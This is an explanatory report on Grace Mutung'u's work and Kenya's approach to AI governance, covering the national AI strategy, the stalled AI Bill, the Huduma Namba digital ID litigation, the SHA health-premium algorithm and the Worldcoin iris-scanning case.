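# Grace Mutung'u on AI governance and national AI policy in Kenya and East Africa

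## Who is Grace Mutung'u, and how has Kenya tried to govern AI since 2018?

Grace Mutung'u, who also publishes as Grace Bomu, is a Kenyan lawyer who studies how governments and companies use personal data. She is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya and a research fellow at the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi. She currently researches digital identity, biometrics (recognising people by fingerprint, face or iris) and AI, according to her biography from Research ICT Africa, a policy institute. She has a law degree from the University of Nairobi and a master's in contemporary diplomacy from the University of Malta. The Internet Society's *Grace Bomu* page lists her as an associate of the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a network and mailing list for people interested in the country's technology policy.

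In 2016/17 she was a senior fellow on information controls at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. In an interview, Women in Identity's *Grace Mutung'u*, she recalled that her work began with internet shutdowns during Ugandan and Kenyan elections. Her interest moved to how data passes between private and public databases when it became clear to her that a government using the internet for its own political ends would not switch it off. She later gave evidence in the court case against Huduma Namba, the national digital ID scheme of 2019, and won the accountability prize in the 2021 Good ID Awards, as reported in Biometric Update's *Kenyans' efforts to improve digital ID prominent among Good ID Awards*. Her writing on AI policy itself is recent and limited. In one piece, she and the legal scholar Kinfe Yilma argue that African states should not copy the European Union's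 AI law.

As of early December 2026, Kenya has no AI-specific law. It has a data protection statute from 2019, a national AI strategy from 2025, a draft AI policy from July 2026, and an AI Bill that a Senate committee wants to shelve. The government uses a strategy to list what it plans to do over several years, and a policy to settle its position and name the responsible bodies. Only an Act of Parliament creates duties and penalties that a court will enforce. Much of the Kenyan argument about AI has been over whether a strategy, a policy or a law should come first.

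### The taskforce, 2018–2019

On 28 February 2018 Joe Mucheru, then Cabinet Secretary (minister) for information and communications technology (ICT), set up a Distributed Ledgers Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* entry lists the legal instrument as Gazette Notice No. 2095. A distributed ledger is a database with matching copies on many computers, which makes it hard to alter an old record unnoticed. Blockchain is the best-known kind. According to CoinJournal, a cryptocurrency news site, Mucheru gave the taskforce's eleven members three months to draw up a roadmap for using the two technologies over the next five to fifteen years, and also wanted advice on how they could help with the "Big Four" agenda, President Uhuru Kenyatta's development plan.

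Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi academic and former permanent secretary in the ICT ministry, chaired the group, which seems to have grown beyond its original eleven members. When it finished, Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, named thirteen members besides Ndemo: Lesley Chege, Stephen Chege, John Gitau, Sachin Kamath, Fred Michuki, Martin Murungi, Mahmoud Noor, Daniel Obam, Elizabeth Ondula, Michael Onyango, Juliana Rotich, John Walubengo and Charity Wayua. The newspaper Business Daily also counted fourteen members. Neither account identifies which members joined later.

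Three months from the notice was the end of May 2018. That November, Onyango told an audience at a university of agriculture and technology that a 192-page report was finished and would go to Mucheru before its public release (Kondo, 2018, *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*). The report was still unpublished the following April, when members of KICTANet's mailing list began to ask why.

Their exchange is in the list's archive, in Wamathai's *Blockchain Taskforce Report* (2019). On 1 April Ali Hussein, a consultant, asked whether the report should have appeared by now, "Almost 9 months later", and asked Ndemo for an update. Mwendwa Kivuva replied with a list of six documents on which the sector was waiting for the government to act, including the taskforce report, a data protection bill and an ICT policy that had been in draft since 2016. A few days later Barrack Otieno mentioned that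 the ministry had just met KEPSA, the private sector's umbrella body, and that he thought it had given some updates there. Wamathai wondered why the other stakeholders had not been invited. These complaints about delay and who gets told were modest, but they recur in nearly every later stage of Kenyan AI policy. Mutung'u does not appear in the thread, and no comment of hers on the taskforce or the later national strategy has come to light.

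Ndemo handed the report to Mucheru on 25 July 2019, almost fourteen months after the original deadline. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption* (2019) gives its title as *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*. Business Daily counted twelve recommendations. The ones that Ndemo presented at the handover, in Korir's account, were mostly about what the state should do with the technologies:

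- use blockchain and AI against corruption, on the ground that nobody can rewrite the records afterwards;
- use them in general elections, to build trust in the vote and head off disputes;
- build a National Payment Gateway, run jointly with private companies, through which banks, cash machines and mobile money would all connect, making transactions cheaper and moving the country away from cash.

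South Africa Today adds a state-issued digital currency, blockchain land registries, and public investment in infrastructure and skills. It also reports that the taskforce recommended government regulation of both technologies, the recommendation that matters most for what came later. The taskforce argued that effective regulation would balance protecting citizens against private innovation. Digital Watch's *Kenya launches AI and blockchain report* says the report focuses mainly on the Big Four: food and nutrition security, affordable housing, manufacturing and universal health coverage.

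The argument that blockchain would curb corruption is weak, at least as Ndemo put it to the ministry. A ledger that nobody can alter protects existing entries from tampering, but it doesn't stop an official from taking a bribe to record the wrong owner of a plot, and it makes that false entry harder to correct. Elections pose a similar problem, since disputes are often about who could vote and how the count ran at the polling station. The coverage of 2019 has little on AI that is distinct from blockchain, and almost any later rule could satisfy the formula "balance protection and innovation."

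Mucheru promised full support for the recommendations and said the document would go to parliament after Kenyans had a chance to comment on it. No AI statute followed. The AI Bill of 2026 came six and a half years after the handover, and Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, calls it Kenya's first attempt at a dedicated AI law.

### The Data Protection Act

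Another item on Kivuva's list did become law when Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in November 2019. The Act has been Kenya's main statute for AI ever since, because the country has had no more specific law.

In outline, the Act requires any organisation that handles personal data to have a lawful ground for doing so, such as the person's consent, and to tell people what it collects and why. People can ask to see their data and have errors corrected. If handling the data is likely to endanger people's rights, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how it will reduce them. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner hears complaints and enforces the Act. With some exceptions, people also have a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them if a machine alone made them.

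That last provision is the closest thing Kenya has to an AI rule, and Ngugi credits the Act with offering "some cover". But the Act applies to an AI system only through the personal data the system uses, so it does not cover a tool that forecasts crop pests from weather records, however badly the tool performs. The word "alone" is easy to get around, because a lender whose software scores every applicant can have a clerk formally approve each decision. The Act also does not require anyone to show the Commissioner that a model is accurate before selling it.

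### The National AI Strategy

The ICT ministry, by then the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, published a draft National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030 in January 2025 and launched the final version on 27 March. According to the OECD's database of national AI policies, the ministry interviewed key informants, ran focus groups, consulted experts, held town hall meetings at innovation hubs in the counties and conducted an online public survey. A working group and a steering committee guided the drafting, and workshops with public bodies and the AI sector validated the result. This was much more consultation than the taskforce's critics on the KICTANet list had been offered. However, the OECD's list of channels does not show what the public's comments changed, and the ministry launched the strategy less than three months after publishing the draft.

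CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the centre where Mutung'u works, sets out the strategy's structure. It has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four "enablers" that support them: governance, talent, investment, and deployment that is fair and ethical. Each of the seven comes with flagship projects. On governance, the government committed itself to four things:

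- a policy on AI and emerging technologies, in line with the strategy;
- "soft" regulation in the meantime, which in general means guidelines, standards and codes that carry no penalties;
- an AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act, with regulations under it, "as AI matures in Kenya";
- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's eye, so that the eventual rules and standards rest on some experience.

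Together, these form a sequence with binding law near the end. There is a sensible case for waiting, because a legislature that writes detailed duties before it knows which systems people use is likely to regulate the wrong ones, and statutes are slow to amend. But the phrase about maturity leaves the timing to the government, so a ministry that doesn't want a law can keep delaying it by saying that AI has not matured yet.

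The strategy's drafters also said that Kenya's readiness was limited because different parts of government were setting AI priorities without coordinating, and events the next year supported their assessment.

### The policy, the Bill and the Cabinet committee

Work on the promised policy began in November 2025. *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026) reports that the ministry led the work with KICTANet, the British High Commission and other international partners, and a technical working group of members from academia, civil society, government and startups. The target completion date was June 2026.

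Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which would regulate AI and create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, was published about halfway through the ministry's drafting of the policy. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) gives the publication date as 19 February 2026, which is often mistaken for the date the Bill was tabled. The first reading, when a bill formally enters the chamber, was on 2 April. The Bill then went to the Senate's ICT committee, which took public comments until 5 May, according to Ngugi (2026) in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*. The Senate was therefore taking comments on a statute while the ministry was still writing the policy, although the strategy had planned for the policy to come first.

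President William Ruto's Cabinet then created its own body, the Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 30 June. Etyang (2026) reports in *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* that the committee is meant to coordinate AI policy across government and oversee the development of governance frameworks. CIPIT calls this a positive step, since a committee of ministers can settle disputes over mandates and funding that a single ministry cannot, but says the committee's contribution will depend on whether it actually connects the Cabinet with the regulators who deal with the detail.

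The draft policy was published in July, a few weeks after its target. Ogada (2026) summarised it in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*, a headline that makes the draft sound more final than it was, since the ministry was still asking for views. The draft would require AI platform providers to ensure that Kenyan law governs data generated in Kenya, and the state would invest in local data centres and computing to rely less on foreign-owned systems. Under the draft, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and should be able to challenge important algorithmic decisions or have them reviewed. A Kenya AI Safety Institute would assess high-risk systems for bias and security before wide deployment. The institute would begin to fill the testing gap in the Data Protection Act if it gets the staff and the legal power to hold a product back. William Kabogo, the current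 ICT Cabinet Secretary, told Kenyans that the choice was "to simply adopt innovation or to shape its future" when he opened a nationwide consultation on the draft at the end of the month (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

By August, enough documents were in circulation to raise the question of who would be in charge, as Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) did. The draft policy proposes a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat in the ministry and technical working groups, in addition to the safety institute. Nyamu's Bill proposes a commissioner, an authority and an advisory committee. If the Senate had passed the Bill first, the policy's council would have been set up alongside bodies that already had their own legal powers. CIPIT notes that the government's separate draft policy on data governance warns against standalone laws that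 lack a common framework, a warning that seems to apply to the AI Bill.

The Bill has since stalled. In August the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo, in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, listed it at the second reading stage with no recorded vote. In October the ICT committee rejected it, saying that its fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi thinks the worry is partly justified, since Kenyan AI firms are mostly startups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. On 4 December Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that a committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and that AI legislation wait. Because this recommendation is not a Senate vote, it does not formally end the Bill.

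Senators could answer the first objection by amending the Bill, with lower fines or lighter duties for small firms. Only a finished policy would answer the second. The strategy also supports putting policy first, and the argument is good in principle, but policies in Kenya can take a long time. The taskforce took seventeen months to do a three-month job, and the 2016 ICT policy was still a draft in 2019.

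The ministry expects a law eventually. Ogada reports that the policy is meant to guide an AI Governance Act, which would give the new safeguards legal force. Until such an Act passes, a Kenyan with a complaint about an AI system has to take it to the Data Protection Commissioner or the courts, and argue it mostly under law that Parliament wrote with databases in mind.

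## What did digital ID teach her about automated decisions in public services?

Mutung'u's views on technology in public services come largely from her work on Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number"), a register of people that did not score them or make predictions about them. She mostly did not extend her conclusions to automated decisions herself, but they apply fairly directly, because when an office serves only people whose records appear on a screen, the database already determines who gets served.

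### The design of Huduma Namba

The scheme had a central population database, the National Integrated Identity Management System, with a unique number and a smart card for each person. In *A Single Source of Truth*, a chapter on Kenya's digital ID schemes, the historian Keren Weitzberg describes agents at makeshift booths in Nairobi in April 2019 photographing documents and faces and scanning fingerprints with tablets from IDEMIA, a French biometrics company. The law also let the state collect DNA and GPS coordinates.

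Kenyans already carried separate cards for national ID, driving, health insurance and social security. Huduma Namba would link these to one central record, so any office could check a person's fingerprint and rely on that record. President Kenyatta called it "the authentic single source of truth on identity in Kenya". The government modelled it loosely on Aadhaar, India's 12-digit biometric number, which shows only that someone is the person who enrolled. Kenya's national ID card also proves citizenship, which gives officials a reason to question applicants closely.

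Mutung'u recalls in *Kenya's transition to digital ID not without risks* that the government announced that people without the number would not get public services, or private ones such as a SIM card. Many people hurried to enrol. In May 2019 the government reported that it had data on about 36 million people.

To enrol, a person had to show a birth certificate or national ID card. Someone with neither could not get the number and would lose access to everything that depended on it. This could happen even if every official followed the rules.

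The cases Mutung'u cites in her later journal article include Kenyans whom the state had wrongly registered as refugees. When agencies keep separate files, an error like that may cause a person trouble at one office and not at the next. When agencies share a central record, the error shows up at every office, and the clerk at the counter probably has no power to correct it.

### Her evidence and her article

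In November 2019, Mutung'u described her evidence in the Huduma Namba case to Women in Identity, focusing on exclusion. Border communities, which most need government services, include many people who have never had birth certificates. A child from the Nubian community, a minority descended from Sudanese soldiers whom the British brought to Kenya, needs the ID cards of both parents and grandparents to get a birth certificate. She said Nubians were among the first to sign up for Huduma Namba because they hoped for a permanent record of their nationality.

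She also objected to keeping all the data in one place when the country had no comprehensive data protection law, and said that people receiving HIV treatment, for example, had reason to worry. Parliament had spent little time on these issues because the scheme arrived in an omnibus bill with 54 amendments. She thought the state had "put the cart before the horse" by starting a big project before it had a comprehensive policy.

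The Research ICT Africa article begins with a young man travelling to Nyeri, about 200 kilometres from Nairobi, for a police clearance certificate. He could apply on his phone, but the police still needed his fingerprints, and the nearest office had no appointment for at least 45 days. Mutung'u uses his case to distinguish checking a document, which an office can do remotely, from authenticating a body, which under the current system requires the person to come in and give a fingerprint.

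She criticises quantitative data because totals such as the 36 million don't show who is missing. People without papers are a minority of Kenyans, but they come disproportionately from communities that the state has already marginalised. The totals also show little about what happens after enrolment. The government texted more than 2.2 million people that their cards were ready, but only about 300,000 responded. Officials suspected that many young people had changed their SIM cards after taking out mobile loans. People may also have seen no urgent need for the card, since the old ID still worked.

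A scheme based on human rights would start with undocumented people. Kenya's registration law requires citizens to present themselves for registration or face criminal penalties, and it lets the registration bureau arrest people for related offences. In an interview published with the article, Mutung'u asked whether the state could send a person found without ID to the ID office instead of arresting them. Officials could also count the children who lack birth certificates and issue the certificates at school. The government could adopt most of these proposals without a new database.

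She came closest to discussing automated decisions in that interview when she worried that digital ID would make services more remote, because people would no longer meet an officer to whom they could "explain any unique issues they may be facing". In 2019, she had said more bluntly that Kenyans wanted to believe AI or better technology could solve everything, and that she doubted it would help unless they dealt with the human problems first.

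### Colonial registration, women and companies

Mutung'u (2022), in *The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Business and Human Rights Journal), traces the history behind these objections to a 1915 colonial law. The law made every African male over 16 register for a *kipande*, a pass that the settler government used to control men's movements. The state therefore built its identity system around men. Being left out of the kipande was hardly a loss at the time, but it became one when people needed identity papers to get services.

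The article attributes the effects on women to their historical exclusion from the system, a failure to recognise their contributions to its newer uses, and a lack of engagement with them about remedies. The cases she cites include single mothers from whom officials demanded an affidavit by the child's father, and stateless women who could not get maternity care without an ID. She argues that because digital ID carries over the existing records and rules, it risks continuing these injustices and making them worse.

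She then turns to the companies. Under the Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and people whom a business harms should have access to a remedy. Respecting rights means investigating what harm the company's work might cause, acting to prevent it and accounting for what the company did. The Principles are not binding, so a firm that ignores them faces no penalty unless national law creates one.

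Huduma Namba shows why the company's part is hard to establish. According to *A Single Source of Truth*, IDEMIA insisted that it had supplied only the enrolment devices and had no role in the software. But the Principles also cover harms directly linked to a company's products through its business relationships, so IDEMIA's reply would not settle whether it had responsibilities under them.

For Mutung'u, a decolonial perspective means separating digital ID from the legacy of colonial rule, checking the growing power of the businesses involved, and understanding human rights in a way that accounts for how gender combines with other disadvantages. She added in the Research ICT Africa interview that current systems rest on a Western idea of identity, in which identity comes from biological descent and the government records it. In her view, this leaves out the community's role and the way identities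 change.

The historical argument is persuasive, because the 2018 scheme was an amendment to a pre-independence registration law. The alternative is less clear. A community that can vouch for a person without papers can also refuse to, and people from border areas already complain of discriminatory vetting. Any system that relied more on local testimony would need a way to challenge that testimony.

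### The courts and Maisha Namba

While the case was pending, the High Court ordered the government to stop using the data and made enrolment voluntary. Melbourne Law School's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* lists the petitioners as the Nubian Rights Forum, the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the state's own Kenya National Commission on Human Rights. In its judgment of 30 January 2020, the court barred the collection of DNA and GPS data and said the scheme should not go ahead without a comprehensive regulatory framework. The judges accepted that some people might be shut out, but did not think this made the whole scheme unconstitutional.

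That was a partial win for the petitioners. In a separate case, the High Court struck down 23 laws, including the one that had created the database, and gave the government nine months to fix them. In October 2021, the court held that the state should have carried out a data protection impact assessment before issuing cards, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation. Parliament never passed the Huduma Namba Bill, and by 2023 the government had dropped the scheme for a similar one, Maisha Namba ("life number"). A court halted that too, until August 2024. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, reported in July that the rollout was continuing despite objections over data protection.

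### The government's case

Officials had real problems to solve. In 2007 the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights described ID registration as discriminatory and open to corruption and fraud. A central biometric register makes it harder to enrol twice under different names, and one card is more convenient than several. Digital records can also save time. In June 2026 Belio Kipsang, the senior official for immigration and citizen services, told the interior minister at a briefing that passports now took three to seven days (Ibrahim, 2026, *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*). Inclusion was also part of the argument, since the government wanted every resident in the register.

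Mutung'u told Women in Identity that digital ID could bring "really positive social and economic benefits" and help the government plan and distribute resources more fairly. But she wants the state to settle the old claims to citizenship before it builds anything that depends on them.

The government's fraud argument doesn't answer Mutung'u's objection, because catching duplicates doesn't help people who cannot enrol at all. The inclusion argument fails for the same reason if enrolment depends on papers that the state has refused to issue. The efficiency argument is stronger. Making most Kenyans wait until every citizenship dispute is over would have serious drawbacks, and Mutung'u gives no count in her article or interviews of the people whom enrolment agents turned away. Her reasoning works best as a case against making the number compulsory, since the state could digitise its records while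 still accepting older documents and reaching the undocumented. Weitzberg complicates both sides' arguments by pointing out that some East Africans have long avoided registration on purpose, to escape state burdens or to keep their options open.

### An algorithm that sets health premiums

In a later case, Kenya's public health insurance system, a computer does calculate something about each household. Reporters from Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian investigated the system and published their findings in May 2026. The investigation was not Mutung'u's, and no comment by her on it has been found.

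The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024. It charges households 2.75 per cent of their income, with a minimum of KSh300 (about US$2.30) a month. Employers deduct the money from salaries, but more than 80 per cent of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslip. The SHA estimates their income through proxy means testing, which uses things that are easier to observe, such as the roof, the toilet and whether the family owns a radio.

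Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* explains that the model uses 43 variables and a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households. Linear regression, a simple form of machine learning, weights each variable by how closely it is associated with a household's spending per person, with separate weights for urban and rural households. To assess a new household, the system adds up the weights that match its answers.

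Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical farming family in Murang'a County. Having a phone adds KSh2,970 to the family's estimated income and electricity adds KSh2,139, while an iron roof subtracts KSh1,710. The family's actual income is KSh11,000 a month, but the model estimates it at KSh18,500. At 2.75 per cent of income, the family would pay about KSh509 instead of KSh303.

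The SHA ignored the reporters' request for details until the Ombudsman intervened. In November 2025 it released the formula and the list of variables, but not the weights. The reporters therefore estimated the weights themselves from four-fifths of the survey households and tested the result on the remaining fifth:

- The urban model explained 66 per cent of the variation in household spending, and the rural model 46 per cent.
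- Among the poorest households, the model overestimated 80 per cent and got 16 per cent right.
- It underestimated more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest.
- It placed 39 per cent of the poorest two-fifths of households above that group.

Regression pulls estimates towards the middle. If two families have the same roof, toilet and radio but one has just lost its harvest, the model estimates the same income for both, which is too high for the family that lost its harvest and too low for the other.

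Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the reconstruction may differ from the system in use, and the reporters did not test whether another way of setting premiums would do better. Academics at three universities reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). Overestimating a poor family's income does not always raise its premium, because every household assessed below about KSh10,900 a month pays the same KSh300.

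Just before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight warned the government that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and that the survey had "very few data points from poverty pockets". David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that officials had knowingly prioritized identifying the rich correctly over identifying the poor. He reasoned that a rich household would never report an undercharge, whereas a poor one could appeal. The design therefore depends on appeals. Florence Atieno, who had struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, used the automated appeal line and got a refusal with no reason.

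The SHA replies that the old fund was worse, as Bosire reports most fully in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. By its figures, informal workers paid the old fund a flat fee that took as much as 5 per cent of their income, while high earners paid as little as 0.17 per cent. The SHA points out that other countries use proxy means testing, that the state pays for households it identifies as destitute, and that members can pay in instalments or ask for a review. It says 92 per cent of informal households are assessed at KSh850 a month or less.

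A percentage of income is fairer than a flat fee if the SHA knows the income, which is the point in dispute. The 92 per cent figure doesn't resolve this, because it includes families that should pay KSh300 but are billed KSh800. The SHA's own breakdown also puts more than half of informal households above KSh500, the old fund's flat monthly fee for informal workers. Those households may be able to afford the higher amount, but only accurate income data would show that.

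Several of Mutung'u's concerns reappear here. The survey includes few poor people, much as the ID register was missing undocumented people. Poor households made up mostly of women are more likely to be classified as non-poor, although the cause is a statistical pattern and not an old pass law. The SHA says it tries to fill in answers from other government databases, so a mistake in one of them could now raise a family's premium. A family whose circumstances don't fit the form has nobody to explain them to unless the appeal process works. The case provides no evidence for her point about birth certificates, which was about getting into a system at all.

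Her warning about totals applies best here. On 18 November 2026 President Ruto told Parliament that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with the SHA, and presented this as evidence that families were protected from medical bills. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, found that the SHA's report to the end of March counted 30.13 million registered people. Of these, 16.81 million were principal members and only 4.78 million were active contributors. High premiums may not explain the whole gap, since people also stop paying when they are healthy or distrust the scheme.

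Ruto has already announced plans to abandon means testing for university funding. In July, Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). The SHA was still assessing informal households by questionnaire in late November.

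## What does the Worldcoin case show about governing AI with existing law?

Worldcoin was a private project, unlike Huduma Namba and the SHA's premium model. It scanned people's irises in Kenya and paid them in cryptocurrency. Kenya had no AI law at the time and hardly any rules on cryptocurrency, so regulators and campaigners relied mainly on the Data Protection Act and the constitutional right to privacy.

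Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026), in *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, see the Worldcoin case as one of a growing number in which local agencies have used existing law to assert digital sovereignty. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how companies and others use data and digital systems on its territory. They also think the case holds lessons for governing AI. The record supports the sovereignty claim fairly well, although the state acted late. The lessons for AI are narrower because Worldcoin needed people to turn up in person.

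### An iris scan for 25 tokens

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded Worldcoin with Alex Blania and Max Novenstern. Two companies called Tools for Humanity, one in San Francisco and one in Berlin, run it. They say they want to create a reliable way to tell humans from AI online, according to *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024). A device called the Orb scans a person's iris, and software turns the image into a unique code to compare with everyone else's. In 2023, Kenyans who agreed to the scan each got a digital ID and 25 tokens worth about KSh7,000 (roughly US$50).

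The iris scans were also training data. The company's consent form covered training AI models on them, according to the High Court of Kenya's 2025 judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, and the company described its first stage to the regulator as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase".

CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* says Worldcoin began collecting data on 31 May 2021. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner found out in March 2022. Mureithi writes that it learned of the project when BuzzFeed approached it for a story. On 23 June the office told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it could show a clear lawful basis. The company stopped signing people up with the Orb but left its app running because it thought the delay was disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers emailed the office to say it would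 go ahead. The office's registration certificate for the Berlin company is dated the next day. The San Francisco company got its certificate in April 2023, and on 30 May the office ordered both companies to stop collecting data immediately.

Worldcoin launched worldwide on 24 July 2023 anyway, with more than 25 scanning centres in Nairobi's malls and supermarkets. Quartz described groups of young people outside one mall, many of them probably short of work, who had heard they could get free money and cash it out through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service. CIPIT says the project registered more than 350,000 Kenyans within a week, a quarter of its users worldwide. At KSh7,000 each, the payments would total about KSh2.45 billion, although the project paid in its own tokens.

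The interior ministry suspended the project on 2 August. The Data Commissioner cancelled both companies' certificates in early September and, as Digital Policy Alert records, suspended operations for 12 months or until the company complied. A parliamentary committee finished its inquiry the same month. In June 2024 the Director of Public Prosecutions closed the criminal case, and the company announced it would resume operations, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin's Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled that collecting the biometric data was unlawful and gave the company seven days to destroy it. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026 (Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data*).

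### The strategy and the pushback

Regulatory entrepreneurship is a business strategy in which a company grows quickly where the law is unclear, then tries to shape the law in its favour. Ride-hailing firms are a familiar example. By the time a city decided whether their service was legal, many of its voters were using it. Mutung'u and colleagues find that Worldcoin took advantage of legal uncertainty, used cryptocurrency to grow fast and lobbied the executive, with partial success.

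The law was much clearer on biometrics than on cryptocurrency or the commercial use of personal data. No one was clearly in charge of cryptocurrency, and the government had not issued the guidelines on commercial data use that the campaigners said the Act required. But the Act already treated biometrics as sensitive data and required consent to be free, specific and informed. A company could reasonably be unsure whether it was allowed to hand out tokens in Kenya, but it had much less reason to doubt that it needed valid consent to scan an iris.

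Payment drove Worldcoin's growth. Tokens attracted users, and the agents who recruited them in malls and at public events earned a daily commission, according to an earlier ruling by the High Court of Kenya (2024). The fast growth also made the regulator's job harder. In 2022 it was writing letters about a field test, and a year later it had to deal with crowds in central Nairobi.

The company's lobbying was most visible in Parliament. Blania told the committee that the government's own digital ID would benefit from iris scans, as Biometric Update's *Worldcoin boom hits a wall in Kenya, despite CEO's pleas* reports, and the company said that the planned smart ID cards would retain more biometric data than the Orb did. The comparison was shrewd in a country that had recently fought over Huduma Namba, but it didn't answer the charge that the company had broken the law. The closure of the criminal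 case doesn't show that the lobbying worked, because Kenya's constitution makes the chief prosecutor independent of ministers.

The parliamentary committee concluded that Tools for Humanity had broken laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybercrime. It wanted the communications regulator to disable the company's platforms and blacklist its websites' IP addresses, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin a threat to Kenya's statehood say lawmakers*. Five organisations also took the company to court, including the Katiba Institute, which had already won a case over Huduma Namba.

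Worldcoin's lawyers said the organisations should have complained to the Data Commissioner first. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected this, because the Act lets only "data subjects", the people whom the data describe, bring a complaint, and the organisations were not among the people whose eyes had been scanned. She let them sue in the public interest and held that the right to privacy binds private companies as well as the state. The ruling on who can sue could matter a good deal for AI, because people rarely know that a company has trained a model on their data, and a system that relies on their complaints will miss most cases.

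### Minimal compliance and the breaches

The court found against Worldcoin on each of the main requirements, although for each one the company had taken some formal step or had an argument.

| Requirement | What the company did or argued | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before handling data | The Berlin company registered in September 2022 and the San Francisco company in April 2023 | The Worldcoin companies and their Kenyan agent all started without valid registration |
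| A lawful basis | It cited contract, legitimate interest, legal obligation and consent | It had no lawful basis |
| Data protection impact assessment | It sent a report in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023 | It failed to conduct the assessment that the Act requires |
| Free, specific and informed consent | It said that taking part was voluntary and that it exchanged no ordinary money for data | The consent was neither free, specific nor informed |
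| Safeguards for data sent abroad | Its form asked users to agree to transfers to Germany and other countries | It showed no evidence of compliance |
| Approval of the Orb as communications equipment | It said that the device needed none | It used the Orb without the approval it needed |

Mutung'u and colleagues write that Worldcoin "minimally complied" with data protection regulations, which sounds milder than the judgment. The two accounts are consistent if minimal compliance means doing the paperwork. The company registered, sent in an assessment and answered the regulator's letters through a law firm, but it continued the practice that the paperwork was meant to control. Most people queuing at a mall would also have taken a registration certificate as official approval, although registration does not mean that the regulator has approved what a company does.

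Justice Aburili called the September 2022 email "utter defiance" of the June directive. Taken literally, the 60 days had run out on 22 August, which she did not address. The company's position was still weak, because the regulator had rejected its legal grounds again on 5 September. The May 2023 order was clearer, and the launch that July is much harder to excuse.

The judge's reasoning on consent is stronger on the sign-up process than on payment. The form asked for a single agreement to several uses, including comparing identifiers, improving algorithms and training AI models, so nobody could accept the ID and refuse the training. Agents also installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. Either fact would undermine consent, whatever the person's motive for signing up. On payment, she said that tokens "could be seen as an irresistible incentive" and then concluded that consent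 was not free, without discussing testimony from anyone who took them. The inference is reasonable, since KSh7,000 is a lot of money to someone out of work. But if courts applied it widely, it would also undermine consent in paid medical research, and the judgment gives little guidance on which payments are acceptable.

The finding on the impact assessment is even less detailed. The regulator had read the company's report and objected to unclear contracts and an unclear legal basis, but Justice Aburili addressed the point in one sentence. Another AI company could not learn from the judgment what an adequate assessment contains.

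The law itself was incomplete on data transfers. Parliament found that Worldcoin stored the data on Amazon's servers in South Africa, according to CIPIT, and the consent form also named the United States, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the Data Commissioner had not approved any contractual clauses for such transfers. A company therefore had to supply a binding legal instrument with protection essentially equivalent to Kenya's, or assess the circumstances and conclude that proper safeguards existed. Worldcoin did not show the court that it had done either.

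CIPIT also lists misleading registration details among the court's findings. The judge recorded this as an allegation by the campaigners but did not rule on it separately.

### From personal rights to state authority

The article's theoretical contribution connects two meanings of sovereignty. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025), an editorial introducing the article and five others, summarises the connection. Individual digital sovereignty means a person's rights over their data, which the state has a duty to protect. The state's authority to regulate digital companies comes from that duty.

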